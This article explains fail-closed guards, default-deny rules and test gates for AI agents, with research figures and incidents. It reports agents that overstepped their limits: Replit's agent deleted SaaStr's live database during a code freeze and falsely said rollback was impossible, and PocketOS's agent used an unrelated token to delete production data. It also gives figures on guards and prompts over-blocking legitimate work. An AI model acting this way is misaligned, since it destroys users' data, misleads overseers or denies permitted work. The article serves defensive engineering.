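# Fail-closed guards and pre-deployment test gates for AI agents that act on real systems

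## What are fail-closed guards and pre-deployment test gates?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell that runs commands, a database or a cloud service. Fail-closed guards and pre-deployment test gates can catch an agent's errors before they affect people who rely on the systems it works on. A guard is a check outside the agent that allows or blocks one action before it runs. A test gate is a point in a release process that a change, or a new version of the agent, cannot get past until specified tests succeed. Guards come from computer security and test gates from software engineering, and both are older than the AI agents companies now use them on.

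Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on other systems. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* lists searching files, writing code, using login keys and contacting outside services among the things an agent can do. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may act on its own mistake before anyone sees it. In April 2026, a coding agent erased the software company PocketOS's live database and the backups in nine seconds.

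An agent acts on the outside world through tool calls, which are structured requests with a tool name and arguments, such as "cancel reservation" with a reservation number. The model only writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out, so a guard can check the request in between. The stakes are highest when the request goes to a production system, which is the live system that customers use rather than a test or staging copy.

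### Three places to stop a change

Suppose a car-rental firm asks an agent to fix a slow booking page. The agent looks at the database, concludes that old records are slowing the search, and proposes a tool call that deletes every reservation more than a year old from the production database. The first chance to stop it comes before the action runs. A guard receives the proposed call and returns a verdict. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write their guards (which they call gates) as a function:

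g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

If the verdict is "reject", the database never receives the command, and the agent gets the reason for the refusal instead of a result.

Suppose the agent then abandons the deletion and rewrites the search code instead. The new code affects no one while it is a draft, so the firm has a second chance to catch a mistake before merging the code into its shared code or releasing it. A test gate runs tests on the changed software, such as whether a booking still goes through and whether the price is correct, and blocks the merge if any test fails. A guard has to be fast because the agent is waiting, whereas tests can run for minutes or hours.

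Suppose the code passes every test but hides one-way rentals from the search results, which no test checks for. The third chance to catch the fault is a staged release, in which the firm gives the new version to perhaps 1% of its customers, watches errors and completed bookings, and widens the release only if those measurements stay healthy. Some customers still encounter the fault, so a staged release only limits harm, while a guard or a test gate can prevent it.

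Not every action passes all three points. The deletion in the example goes straight to the production database, with no merge or gradual release, and takes effect for every customer at once. Of the three checks, only a guard could have stopped it. A new version of the agent, however, is software like any other, so the firm can hold it at a test gate and then release it to a few users first.

A check's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions or faulty changes that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions or sound changes that it stops. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, measured both for a range of guards in simulated business databases. Their main test has 1,070 episodes, half of them built around a request meant to make the agent break a company rule. PolicyGuard-4B, a small model specialised for this work, let a forbidden call run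 in 32.5% of the risky episodes and blocked something in 2.8% of the harmless ones. Phi-4, a general model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard, let a forbidden call run in 15.0% of the risky episodes but blocked something in 28.4% of the harmless ones. Stricter guards often block this much harmless work, but not always. A guard that the researchers trained on examples from the same kind of environment did better than Phi-4 on both measures, with a miss rate of 8.2% and a false-block rate of 7.5%.

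Percentages like these can mislead because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, ten of them dangerous, and its guard misses 10% of dangerous calls and blocks 5% of harmless ones. The guard catches nine of the ten dangerous calls but also blocks about 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of the calls it blocks are harmless. The same effect appeared in one of Reddy and colleagues' guards, a check on airline baggage rules, where 40 of the 42 blocked calls were legitimate.

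### Two meanings of "fail closed"

People use "fail closed" for two different properties. One is default deny, which forbids everything that no rule expressly allows. If the rental firm's rules permit an agent to read and create reservations but don't mention deleting them, a working guard blocks the deletion. The other property is that the guard blocks an action when the check itself breaks, for example because the service that holds the rules times out, the guard crashes, or it cannot interpret the command. A guard that lets the action through in those cases fails open. Awesome Copilot's *Agent Safety*, a set of guidelines for developers, has separate entries for denying an action if a check errors or is ambiguous and for defining an explicit list of the tools that an agent may use. It is clearer to use "fail closed" only for the broken check and "default deny" for the missing rule.

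A guard can have either property without the other. One with a strict list of permitted actions can still allow every call while its server is down, and one with only a short list of forbidden commands can block every call when it crashes. Reddy and colleagues' guards have neither property. They allow any call that no rule rejects. They also allow a call if the guard's own code raises an error during it, which Reddy and colleagues chose so that bugs in the guards would not create new false blocks.

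"Fail-safe" names a goal, and the hazard determines whether failing open or failing closed achieves it. When the power fails, a fire door must unlock, but a bank vault must stay locked. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives an example of one door that does both, a shop's emergency exit that lets people out in an emergency but doesn't let outsiders in. For an agent, blocking a deletion usually causes a delay, but blocking a command to restore a crashed service prolongs the outage.

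### Where the ideas come from

The guard dates back to around 1970, when the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who would write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, an idea it credited to Butler Lampson, G. S. Graham, Peter Denning and others. Whenever a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with users down the side, files and devices along the top, and "read", "write" or nothing in each cell.

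Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. Nobody must be able to tamper with it, it must run every time, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. He gave Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, as an example that failed to meet them. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system suspended that check while working on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the mechanism either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

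Recent guards for agents use almost the same design. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the core of the operating system, and evaluates each before it executes, so that a denied operation never takes effect. *Agenra* (2026) places a monitor in front of the agent's tool calls and prevents the agent from changing the policy, as Anderson's rule against tampering requires. His requirement that the monitor be small is harder to meet. Shang and colleagues' trained guard is a language model with 14 billion parameters, which is too large to test exhaustively.

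*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which matter here. One is fail-safe defaults, now called default deny, under which a system refuses access unless it has been explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permissions usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets through something forbidden, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

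Complete mediation, the other principle, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a check is especially likely to be out of action. Complete mediation therefore bears on what a guard should do when it breaks, even though their "fail-safe defaults" mostly concerns missing permissions. They were also wary of saving time by reusing earlier verdicts, since the authority behind a verdict may change. *AgentBouncer* uses a language model to judge calls that its fixed rules do not cover, and reuses the verdict when the same request recurs in that run. That may well be a sensible way to save time within one task, but Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to examine such shortcuts sceptically.

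### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a guard

Many companies put rules such as "never delete production data" and "always ask first" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every task. These rules are neither default deny nor fail closed, because they contain no check. The model receives them along with the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls, and produces its next call from all of this text. If that call is a deletion, the database, which has no access to the prompt, carries it out.

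After the deletion, PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such advisory rules "Pretty Please" requests and recommends against relying on them wherever a hard mechanism is available.

Putting the rules in an agent's prompt greatly reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. In Shang and colleagues' main test, the agent (Claude Sonnet 5) ran a forbidden call in 98.5% of risky episodes when it had not seen the rules, and in 14.8% when they were in its prompt. The prompted agent also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a weaker effect, with violations falling from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. The prompt in that experiment stated the organisation's general rules but left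 out the facts about particular entities that the agent needed to apply them. Without those facts, an agent may break a rule even while trying to follow it, so a guard that can look them up might help where more obedience would not.

Such violations are also often silent. Reddy and colleagues studied an airline booking simulation in which the tools accept any well-formed request, so the cancellation tool cancels a ticket even when the fare rules forbid it. With a cheap model as the agent, 78% of the failures they observed left the database in a wrong state and produced no error message.

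An outside guard is not necessarily more accurate than a prompt. In the main test by Shang and colleagues, six of nine guard configurations let through more violations than an agent that had the rules in its prompt and no guard. The guards were screening an agent that had never seen the rules, so this compares a guard alone with a prompt alone, though a company can use both. Enforcement makes the guard's verdict binding, so a blocked call does not run, however the agent arrived at it. Only measurement can show whether the guard blocks the right calls.

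### What a check needs before it reduces harm

A firm can install a guard or a test gate and prevent nothing. The check has to run on the dangerous action, recognise the fault, and actually stop it, and these multiply:

share of dangerous actions prevented = P(runs) × P(recognises, if it runs) × P(stops, if it recognises)

At 90% each, the check prevents about 73%, which is a good deal worse than any one of the three figures suggests.

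Whether a check runs depends on the route an action takes. Railway, the cloud provider that PocketOS used, gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, according to Abdelwahab on the company's blog. But Tom's Hardware quotes Railway admitting that deletions made through the API, which agents tend to use, were immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the delay to API deletions.

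*Agenra* points out that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. Similarly, a test gate cannot catch a fault that nobody has written a test for.

Shang and colleagues found that a guard can recognise a fault without stopping it. Their guards can answer on a scale from "pass" to "block", with milder responses such as "verify" in between, and only "block" prevented a call from running. One untrained guard flagged 96.7% of the forbidden calls, but a forbidden call still ran in 19.6% of the risky episodes, largely because so many of the flags were milder than "block". A test gate has the same defect if a failing test only posts a warning and lets the release continue.

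The harm a guard causes has to be weighed against the harm it prevents. An agent that is refused still has a task to finish, and it may respond badly. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent kept running into the same refusal and never found a permitted plan. With a stronger model, three tasks in which the guards intervened came out worse than they had without guards, although the overall success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix builds guards for agents, says in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that requiring human approval for every production-related action makes agents nearly useless during incidents. A team with a stalled agent and a live outage has a strong reason to switch the guard off.

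## What happened when agents damaged live systems?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted the production databases of two small companies, SaaStr and PocketOS. In the same period, Amazon had a cloud outage and a week of failures on its shopping site, though it disputes how much AI was to blame for either. All four incidents affected systems in everyday use, unlike the accidents agents caused during safety tests.

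### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it on Replit, a platform where the user describes the software in plain language and an agent writes it. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when Lemkin had said that nothing was to change. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

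The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent kept changing code even though Lemkin warned it eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised, so an agent experimenting on a draft could alter real records. There was no guard in place, and only a guard could have stopped this deletion, as with the one in the car-rental example.

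The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. Fortune reports that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr blames the false answer partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal backup documentation. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The agent also said it deleted the data because it "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and that explanation deserves the same suspicion.

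Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and that weekend the company began giving apps separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this separation as a beta feature. The agent works on the development database by default, so a mistaken deletion destroys test data. Replit also improved its restore function and announced a planning-only mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risk to code or data.

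Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction. Planning-only mode is weaker. SaaStr doubts that it amounts to a real code freeze, and it presumably protects a project only while the user stays in that mode.

### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, use the company's coding agent, Kiro, on their own systems. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. An environment is the servers, settings and data on which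 a service runs. Rebuilding one can be a sensible way to repair a test copy, but on a live system customers lose the service until the rebuild ends.

The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon replied that the event affected only this service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that gave the engineer broader access than expected. Amazon added that any developer tool or manual command could have caused the same problem. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

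Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the incident, but in both accounts the access controls allowed an action they should have refused. The newspaper reported that AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that the engineer did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. Amazon says the engineer's permissions were too broad.

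The disagreement is over whether using an agent made the accident more likely. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, but its statement gives no figures. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but the misconfigured role doesn't show whether a person would have thought it a good idea.

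Accounts also conflict over a second incident, which several employees told the Financial Times involved a different Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Those statements could both be true if the incident happened outside AWS. However, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that "we've already seen at least two production outages", and nobody outside the company can check either account.

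By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and users can configure which actions it may take. It is unclear from Amazon's statements whether the engineer approved the change or had turned off the authorisation requests. Better information on the approval screen might have helped if the engineer approved the change without recognising the danger, but it would have made no difference if the requests were off.

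Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards only after the event "sits uneasily" with the explanation of user error. That seems too harsh, because a second reviewer is also a reasonable response to human error. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI, so on her view the agent exposed a gap that existed before Kiro.

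Developers elsewhere often skip reviews too. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. The survey comes from SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool and so has an interest in the result.

### Amazon's shopping site, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported losses for two of them. Amazon lost about 120,000 orders on 2 March because the checkout showed wrong delivery times, and a further 6.3 million on 5 March because of an outage that lasted nearly six hours. During the outage, customers could not complete purchases, see prices or open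 their account details. Amazon attributed it to an erroneous "software code deployment".

These are by far the largest losses in the four cases, and they have the weakest connection to AI. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the note, safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established". Roytburg, also citing the Financial Times, adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the managers' meeting about the outages.

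Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But Amazon was describing outages from a single week, while the briefing note described a pattern that went back to the third quarter of the previous year. Amazon could be right about that week without disproving the longer trend, and it has not published a list of the earlier incidents.

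No guard on tool calls would have stopped the wiki error, because the AI tool only gave advice and a person acted on it. Amazon said its systems had let the engineer's error "have broader impact than it should have", which points to a failure to contain the damage. The faulty deployment of 5 March also got past whatever tests Amazon ran on it. If Amazon staged the release, that did not limit the fault to a small share of shoppers. Amazon has not said publicly which tests it ran or how widely it released the change at first, so it is hard to say which check failed.

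#### The 90-day reset

According to internal documents that several outlets reported, Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers' orders and payments. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called the aim "controlled friction". Engineers had to document changes to these systems, and the changes had to pass automated reliability checks. The changes also needed two reviews before deployment, according to NDTV, which cited Business Insider's account of the documents.

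The Financial Times reported a separate rule that would require a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer. Amazon denies this, and its own statement says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, covers both the report and the denial. The denial is consistent with the reset, which applies to changes based on the system they affect, regardless of who or what wrote them. That is arguably the better design, because a bad price calculation does the same damage whether a person or an agent wrote it, and a rule for AI-assisted changes would depend on engineers honestly reporting how much they had used AI.

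If the reset began in March, it should have ended by the end of June. Amazon does not appear to have published any results, such as the number of severe incidents before and after. Even those numbers would be hard to interpret, because Amazon started the reset after an exceptionally bad week and incidents would probably have fallen anyway. It also introduced the reviews, documentation and automated checks together, so nobody could tell from a fall in incidents which of them had worked.

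*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, November 2026) reported that Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. The change may reduce the pressure to use AI tools for their own sake, but it doesn't add a check on what those tools do.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Published dates for the deletion of its database vary. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement on 23 April, which makes it 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* lists the same date.

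The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes the following chain of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the test copy of the system, when it met a credential mismatch. The login details it had did not match the ones it needed.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the cloud provider Railway.
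3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The same token could also delete production data.
4. It sent Railway one deletion request. Railway's API did not ask for confirmation and carried out the request at once.
5. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups with it, so both disappeared. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

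When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises skepticism about such details because they come from the chatbot. The deletion request is stronger evidence because Crane and Railway both published it.

#### The safeguards that did not stop it

PocketOS had relied partly on written rules. One rule, which the agent quoted afterwards, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The intention behind the rule clearly covers deleting a cloud disk, but the wording does not, because git is a tool for tracking versions of code. A guard that enforced the exact wording would have let the request through.

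Cursor's documentation also describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands or tool calls that might destroy a production environment. Crane does not establish whether this feature checked the request and wrongly allowed it, or never checked it. He mentions an earlier failure of another Cursor safeguard, Plan Mode, which the company markets as restricting an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. In December 2025, after an agent had deleted files despite instructions to stop, a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in how Plan Mode enforced that restriction.

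Narrower token permissions could also have stopped the request. Crane says every Railway token gives unlimited access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes this on Railway's behalf. He says that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

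A token restricted to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but a token for managing a live site's domains has to work in production. To prevent this deletion, a production token would have had to be limited to changing domains. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but he does not say that they limit which operations it can perform. Crane asks for tokens that companies can restrict by operation as well as by environment.

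Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. Cooper did not say which evals he meant, but Abdelwahab describes a set that continuously tests Railway's own built-in agent. Those tests could not have prevented this deletion, because another company's agent sent the request directly to the API.

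#### Damage and recovery

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

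More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it recovered the data within days. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable to the customer. Part of the delay occurred because a support engineer thought someone else was already working on the case, a Railway spokesperson told Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Railway now delays deleting backups as well as volumes.

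Chandler describes a similar accident at DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake, and while trying to remove them it deleted the production database. AWS restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev wrote that letting the agent run Terraform's commands for planning changes, applying them and destroying infrastructure had removed the last safety layer. He responded by adding precautions outside the agent. He made more backups, tested every day that he could restore them, and turned on settings that protect the database from deletion.

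### What accidents can and cannot tell us

The agents that deleted the SaaStr and PocketOS databases already had the access they needed and didn't have to get around a working barrier. The same was true of AWS's Kiro, if the Financial Times is right. The missing safeguards were a boundary between test and live data at SaaStr, a second person's approval at AWS, and a narrower token and a delay before the deletion took effect at PocketOS.

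It is harder to show that the missing check would have worked. The case is strongest for SaaStr, because an agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it. The case is weaker for Kiro, where a second engineer might also have approved the rebuild. For PocketOS, the answer depends on the form of the check, because the agent might have confirmed the request itself if Railway had asked for confirmation in its reply. Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as approval through a separate channel.

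We can't tell from accidents how often checks work, because prevented accidents rarely become public. Suppose two firms each have one accidental deletion in a year. They would look the same to someone reading the news, even if one firm's guard had blocked 99 of 100 dangerous calls (a 1% miss rate) and the other's had let through the only one it faced (a 100% miss rate).

Nobody can work out how often agents cause harm, because nobody has a count of everything agents do. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The rate would be about one in 1,400 if those cases came from a million tasks, but about one in 1.4 million if they came from a billion. The count also mixes deception with honest overreach and leaves out unreported cases.

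Accidents like these may never become public if the customers and staff who know about them stay quiet. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs on X, where the posts drew wide attention. The press learned of the Kiro outage from anonymous employees about two months after it happened, and Amazon said no customer had asked about it.

Incident databases inherit these gaps and sometimes add errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) relies on press reports, a blog post and Amazon's rebuttal for the Kiro case, and gives an approximate date. Its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, records significant data loss but not the later recovery, so counting permanent data losses from such entries would give the wrong total.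 It also files PocketOS, which mainly serves car-rental firms, under real estate.

The people who know most about an accident also have a stake in how it is described. Crane had contacted lawyers when he published his account, Railway was defending its product, and Amazon sells the agent that its engineers were using. They are most reliable when they admit something damaging to themselves, as Railway did when it said that its API deleted data immediately. Estimating a check's miss rate, however, requires knowing how many dangerous actions it faced. Experiments like the one by Shang and colleagues can supply that number because the researchers create the dangerous requests themselves.

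## How does a guard stop an action before it runs?

When an agent proposes a tool call, a guard, which is software between the agent and the tool, intercepts it. The guard reads the facts it needs from the live system, such as a ticket's fare class, and applies a rule to the call and those facts. It then either lets the tool run or refuses the call and returns a reason.

The function g(tool, arguments, state) → allow or reject includes the state because the same call can be harmless or disastrous depending on what it acts on. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, give the example of TerminateInstances, a cloud command that permanently shuts down servers. An agent that has misread which system it is working on can write the command correctly but target a critical database. A guard therefore has to look up what the server is for instead of relying on the agent's belief.

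In Reddy and colleagues' design, a guard can read the database but not change it, and it never uses a language model, so the same call in the same state always gets the same verdict. When several guards apply, they run in order until one refuses the call. The guard in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the agent's own statements.

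Fixed rules also take very little time to check. Yu and colleagues' guard decides in microseconds, and the guard by He and Yu adds a median of 12.4 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues' simulations took 74% longer with a comparison guard that used a language model to check every change.

### Cancelling an airline booking

The airline simulation that Reddy and colleagues used descends from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent must follow a company's written policy while helping a customer. The airline's policy lets a customer cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business tickets can still be cancelled, but economy and basic economy tickets need travel insurance that covers the customer's reason. The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), specifies that the insurance covers health and weather. If the customer has already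 flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case instead of cancelling.

A guard for this rule could look like this:

```
guard(tool, args, state):
    if tool is not "cancel_reservation":
        return allow
    booking = state.reservations[args.reservation_id]

    if any flight in booking has departed:
        return reject("Part of this trip has been flown. Transfer the case.")
    if state.now - booking.created_at <= 24 hours:
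        return allow
    if the airline has cancelled a flight in booking:
        return allow
    if booking.cabin is "business":
        return allow
    if booking.has_insurance and args.reason is "health" or "weather":
        return allow
    return reject("No ground for cancellation applies to this booking.")
```

Suppose a customer wants to cancel an uninsured economy ticket. She booked it three days ago but tells the agent she booked it this morning. The agent believes her and proposes the cancellation. The guard compares the current time with the booking's creation time in the database, finds no other ground for cancelling, and rejects the call. The agent can then offer to change the flight, which the policy allows for economy tickets. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a customer misleads the agent in much the same way. The agent handled that task correctly in all 16 runs with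 the guards on and in at most one of 16 without them.

The order of the checks matters. The policy says customers can "always" cancel business flights, but the ban on cancelling partly flown trips applies to them too. If the programmer had put the business-class check first, the guard would let the agent cancel a partly flown trip.

The insurance check is weaker than the others. The database records whether the customer bought insurance but not whether she is ill, so the guard has to rely on the reason she gave the agent. A customer who falsely says "health" gets through. A better-written rule wouldn't fix this, but the airline could ask for a doctor's note or send insurance cases to a member of staff.

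Reddy and colleagues audited 161 calls that their cancellation guard had blocked and found that the correct solution to the task required none of them. Their baggage guard had a much worse record. The audit covered only blocked calls, so it doesn't measure how often the cancellation guard missed calls it should have blocked.

### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

The airline needs this guard because its cancellation tool carries out any well-formed call. The policy includes a warning to the agent that the API does not check whether a booking is eligible.

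A self-enforcing tool checks its own preconditions. The same benchmark includes an online shop whose cancellation tool works only if the order is still pending and the reason is valid. A forbidden call returns an error message to the agent and leaves the shop's records unchanged.

A guard in front of a tool that does its own checks mostly repeats those checks, and may disagree with them. When Reddy and colleagues added guards to eight shop tasks, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 40 of 64 without them. The difference could be chance, but much of it came from a bug in the guards, which blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted.

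Making every tool enforce its own rules would be simpler, but some policies are harder to build into tools than others. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, counted 32 validation checks in the shop's tools and only 18 in the airline's, although the airline's policy has nearly twice as many "if" clauses. In the shop, eligibility depends on a single status field, and changing an order usually moves it into a status that blocks further changes. An airline reservation keeps its status after a change, and the airline's policy allows cancellation on any of four grounds. Cao suggests that complex policies are harder to build into tools, but acknowledges that comparing two businesses can't separate the effect of a complex policy from that of weak tools. A company also can't add checks to another firm's API, as PocketOS couldn't with Railway's.

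Tools also vary in how much of a policy they enforce themselves. Yu and colleagues turned both written policies into guards and tested them with a 26-billion-parameter model as the agent. The guards reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Some of the shop's violations were failures to get the customer's confirmation, which a tool can't detect if it checks only the order's status. So a guard adds most in front of permissive tools, but it can still be useful elsewhere for rules that a tool leaves out.

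### Languages for writing rules

The cancellation guard above is ordinary program code, which the people responsible for a policy may be unable to review. Rule languages try to make the rule itself readable. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed one whose rules have a trigger (the event to watch for), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what happens if they do). A rule for the car-rental firm's database might read:

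```
rule @inspect_booking_deletion
trigger
    RunDatabaseCommand
check
    is_production
    deletes_bookings
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Each condition is the name of a short function that returns true or false. Here, "user_inspection" pauses the agent and asks a person whether to proceed. A rule can also end the task, run a prepared action, or ask the model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider leaves the decision to the model, so on its own it is closer to a prompt than to a guard. Wang and colleagues' system checked the conditions in less than three milliseconds on average, in tasks that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

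An AgentSpec rule intervenes only if all its conditions hold, and an action that matches no rule goes ahead. To deny by default, a rule writer has to put a list of permitted things inside a condition. Wang and colleagues did this in a rule for a household robot, which may pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that can safely get wet. If the robot plans to fill a mug with water and pour it over a laptop, the guard lets it find and fill the mug but blocks the pouring. That one rule covered 96 of the risky scenarios in their tests.

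Other researchers use existing languages for their rules. According to Yu and colleagues, the FORGE system uses policies written in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from logical rules, and another project translates agent instructions into Cedar, a language for access permissions. Because these languages are formal, software can analyse the rules before anyone relies on them. FORGE, for example, can look for contradictory or redundant rules.

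Some rules concern the order of calls. A bank might require an agent to verify a customer's identity before opening her account, and a guard can enforce this only if it has a record of earlier calls. For example, one of Reddy and colleagues' guards blocks a change to any record that the agent has not yet read in the current session. Of the 90 calls it blocked, 20 were legitimate.

The Agent-C system expresses such rules more generally and applies them earlier than an ordinary guard does, while the model is still writing the call, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026). It blocks text that would break a rule, so the model produces a permitted call instead of receiving a refusal. With Agent-C, GPT-5's rate of conformity to the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 77.4% to 100%. These figures measure conformity with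 the formal rules, so a perfect score doesn't show that the rules themselves are adequate.

### Controls that need no judgement

Some controls prevent damage without examining individual calls. If an agent's login has no permission to delete bookings, the database rejects every deletion the agent attempts, and nobody has to write a rule about which deletions are reasonable.

Narrow credentials can limit an agent to one system, certain operations, or a short period. They also help stop an agent from bypassing the guard through a second route into the database. He and Yu prove that their design executes only permitted actions, but the proof assumes that every change passes through their checker. The PocketOS agent would have broken that assumption when it found a powerful token in an unrelated file. Ariel Assaraf of Coralogix told Help Net Security that his company's agents never receive unrestricted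 credentials. A firm can go further and give the database login only to the guard, so the agent has no other route.

Separate staging and production accounts extend Replit's separation of databases to whole environments, so a staging login has no permissions in production. The separation fails if someone leaves a production key among the staging files. An agent confined to staging also can't fix a fault in production, and someone else has to move its work into production.

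Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour window, gives people time to notice a mistake. It doesn't help when an agent overwrites data, for example by setting every rental price to zero.

Backups can also recover overwritten data if the agent's credentials don't let it delete the backups. They should be kept in a separate account, unlike PocketOS's ordinary backups, which disappeared with its database. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose up to a day of bookings. Neither backups nor delayed deletion can recall an email or, in many cases, a payment, so a company needs a check before those actions run.

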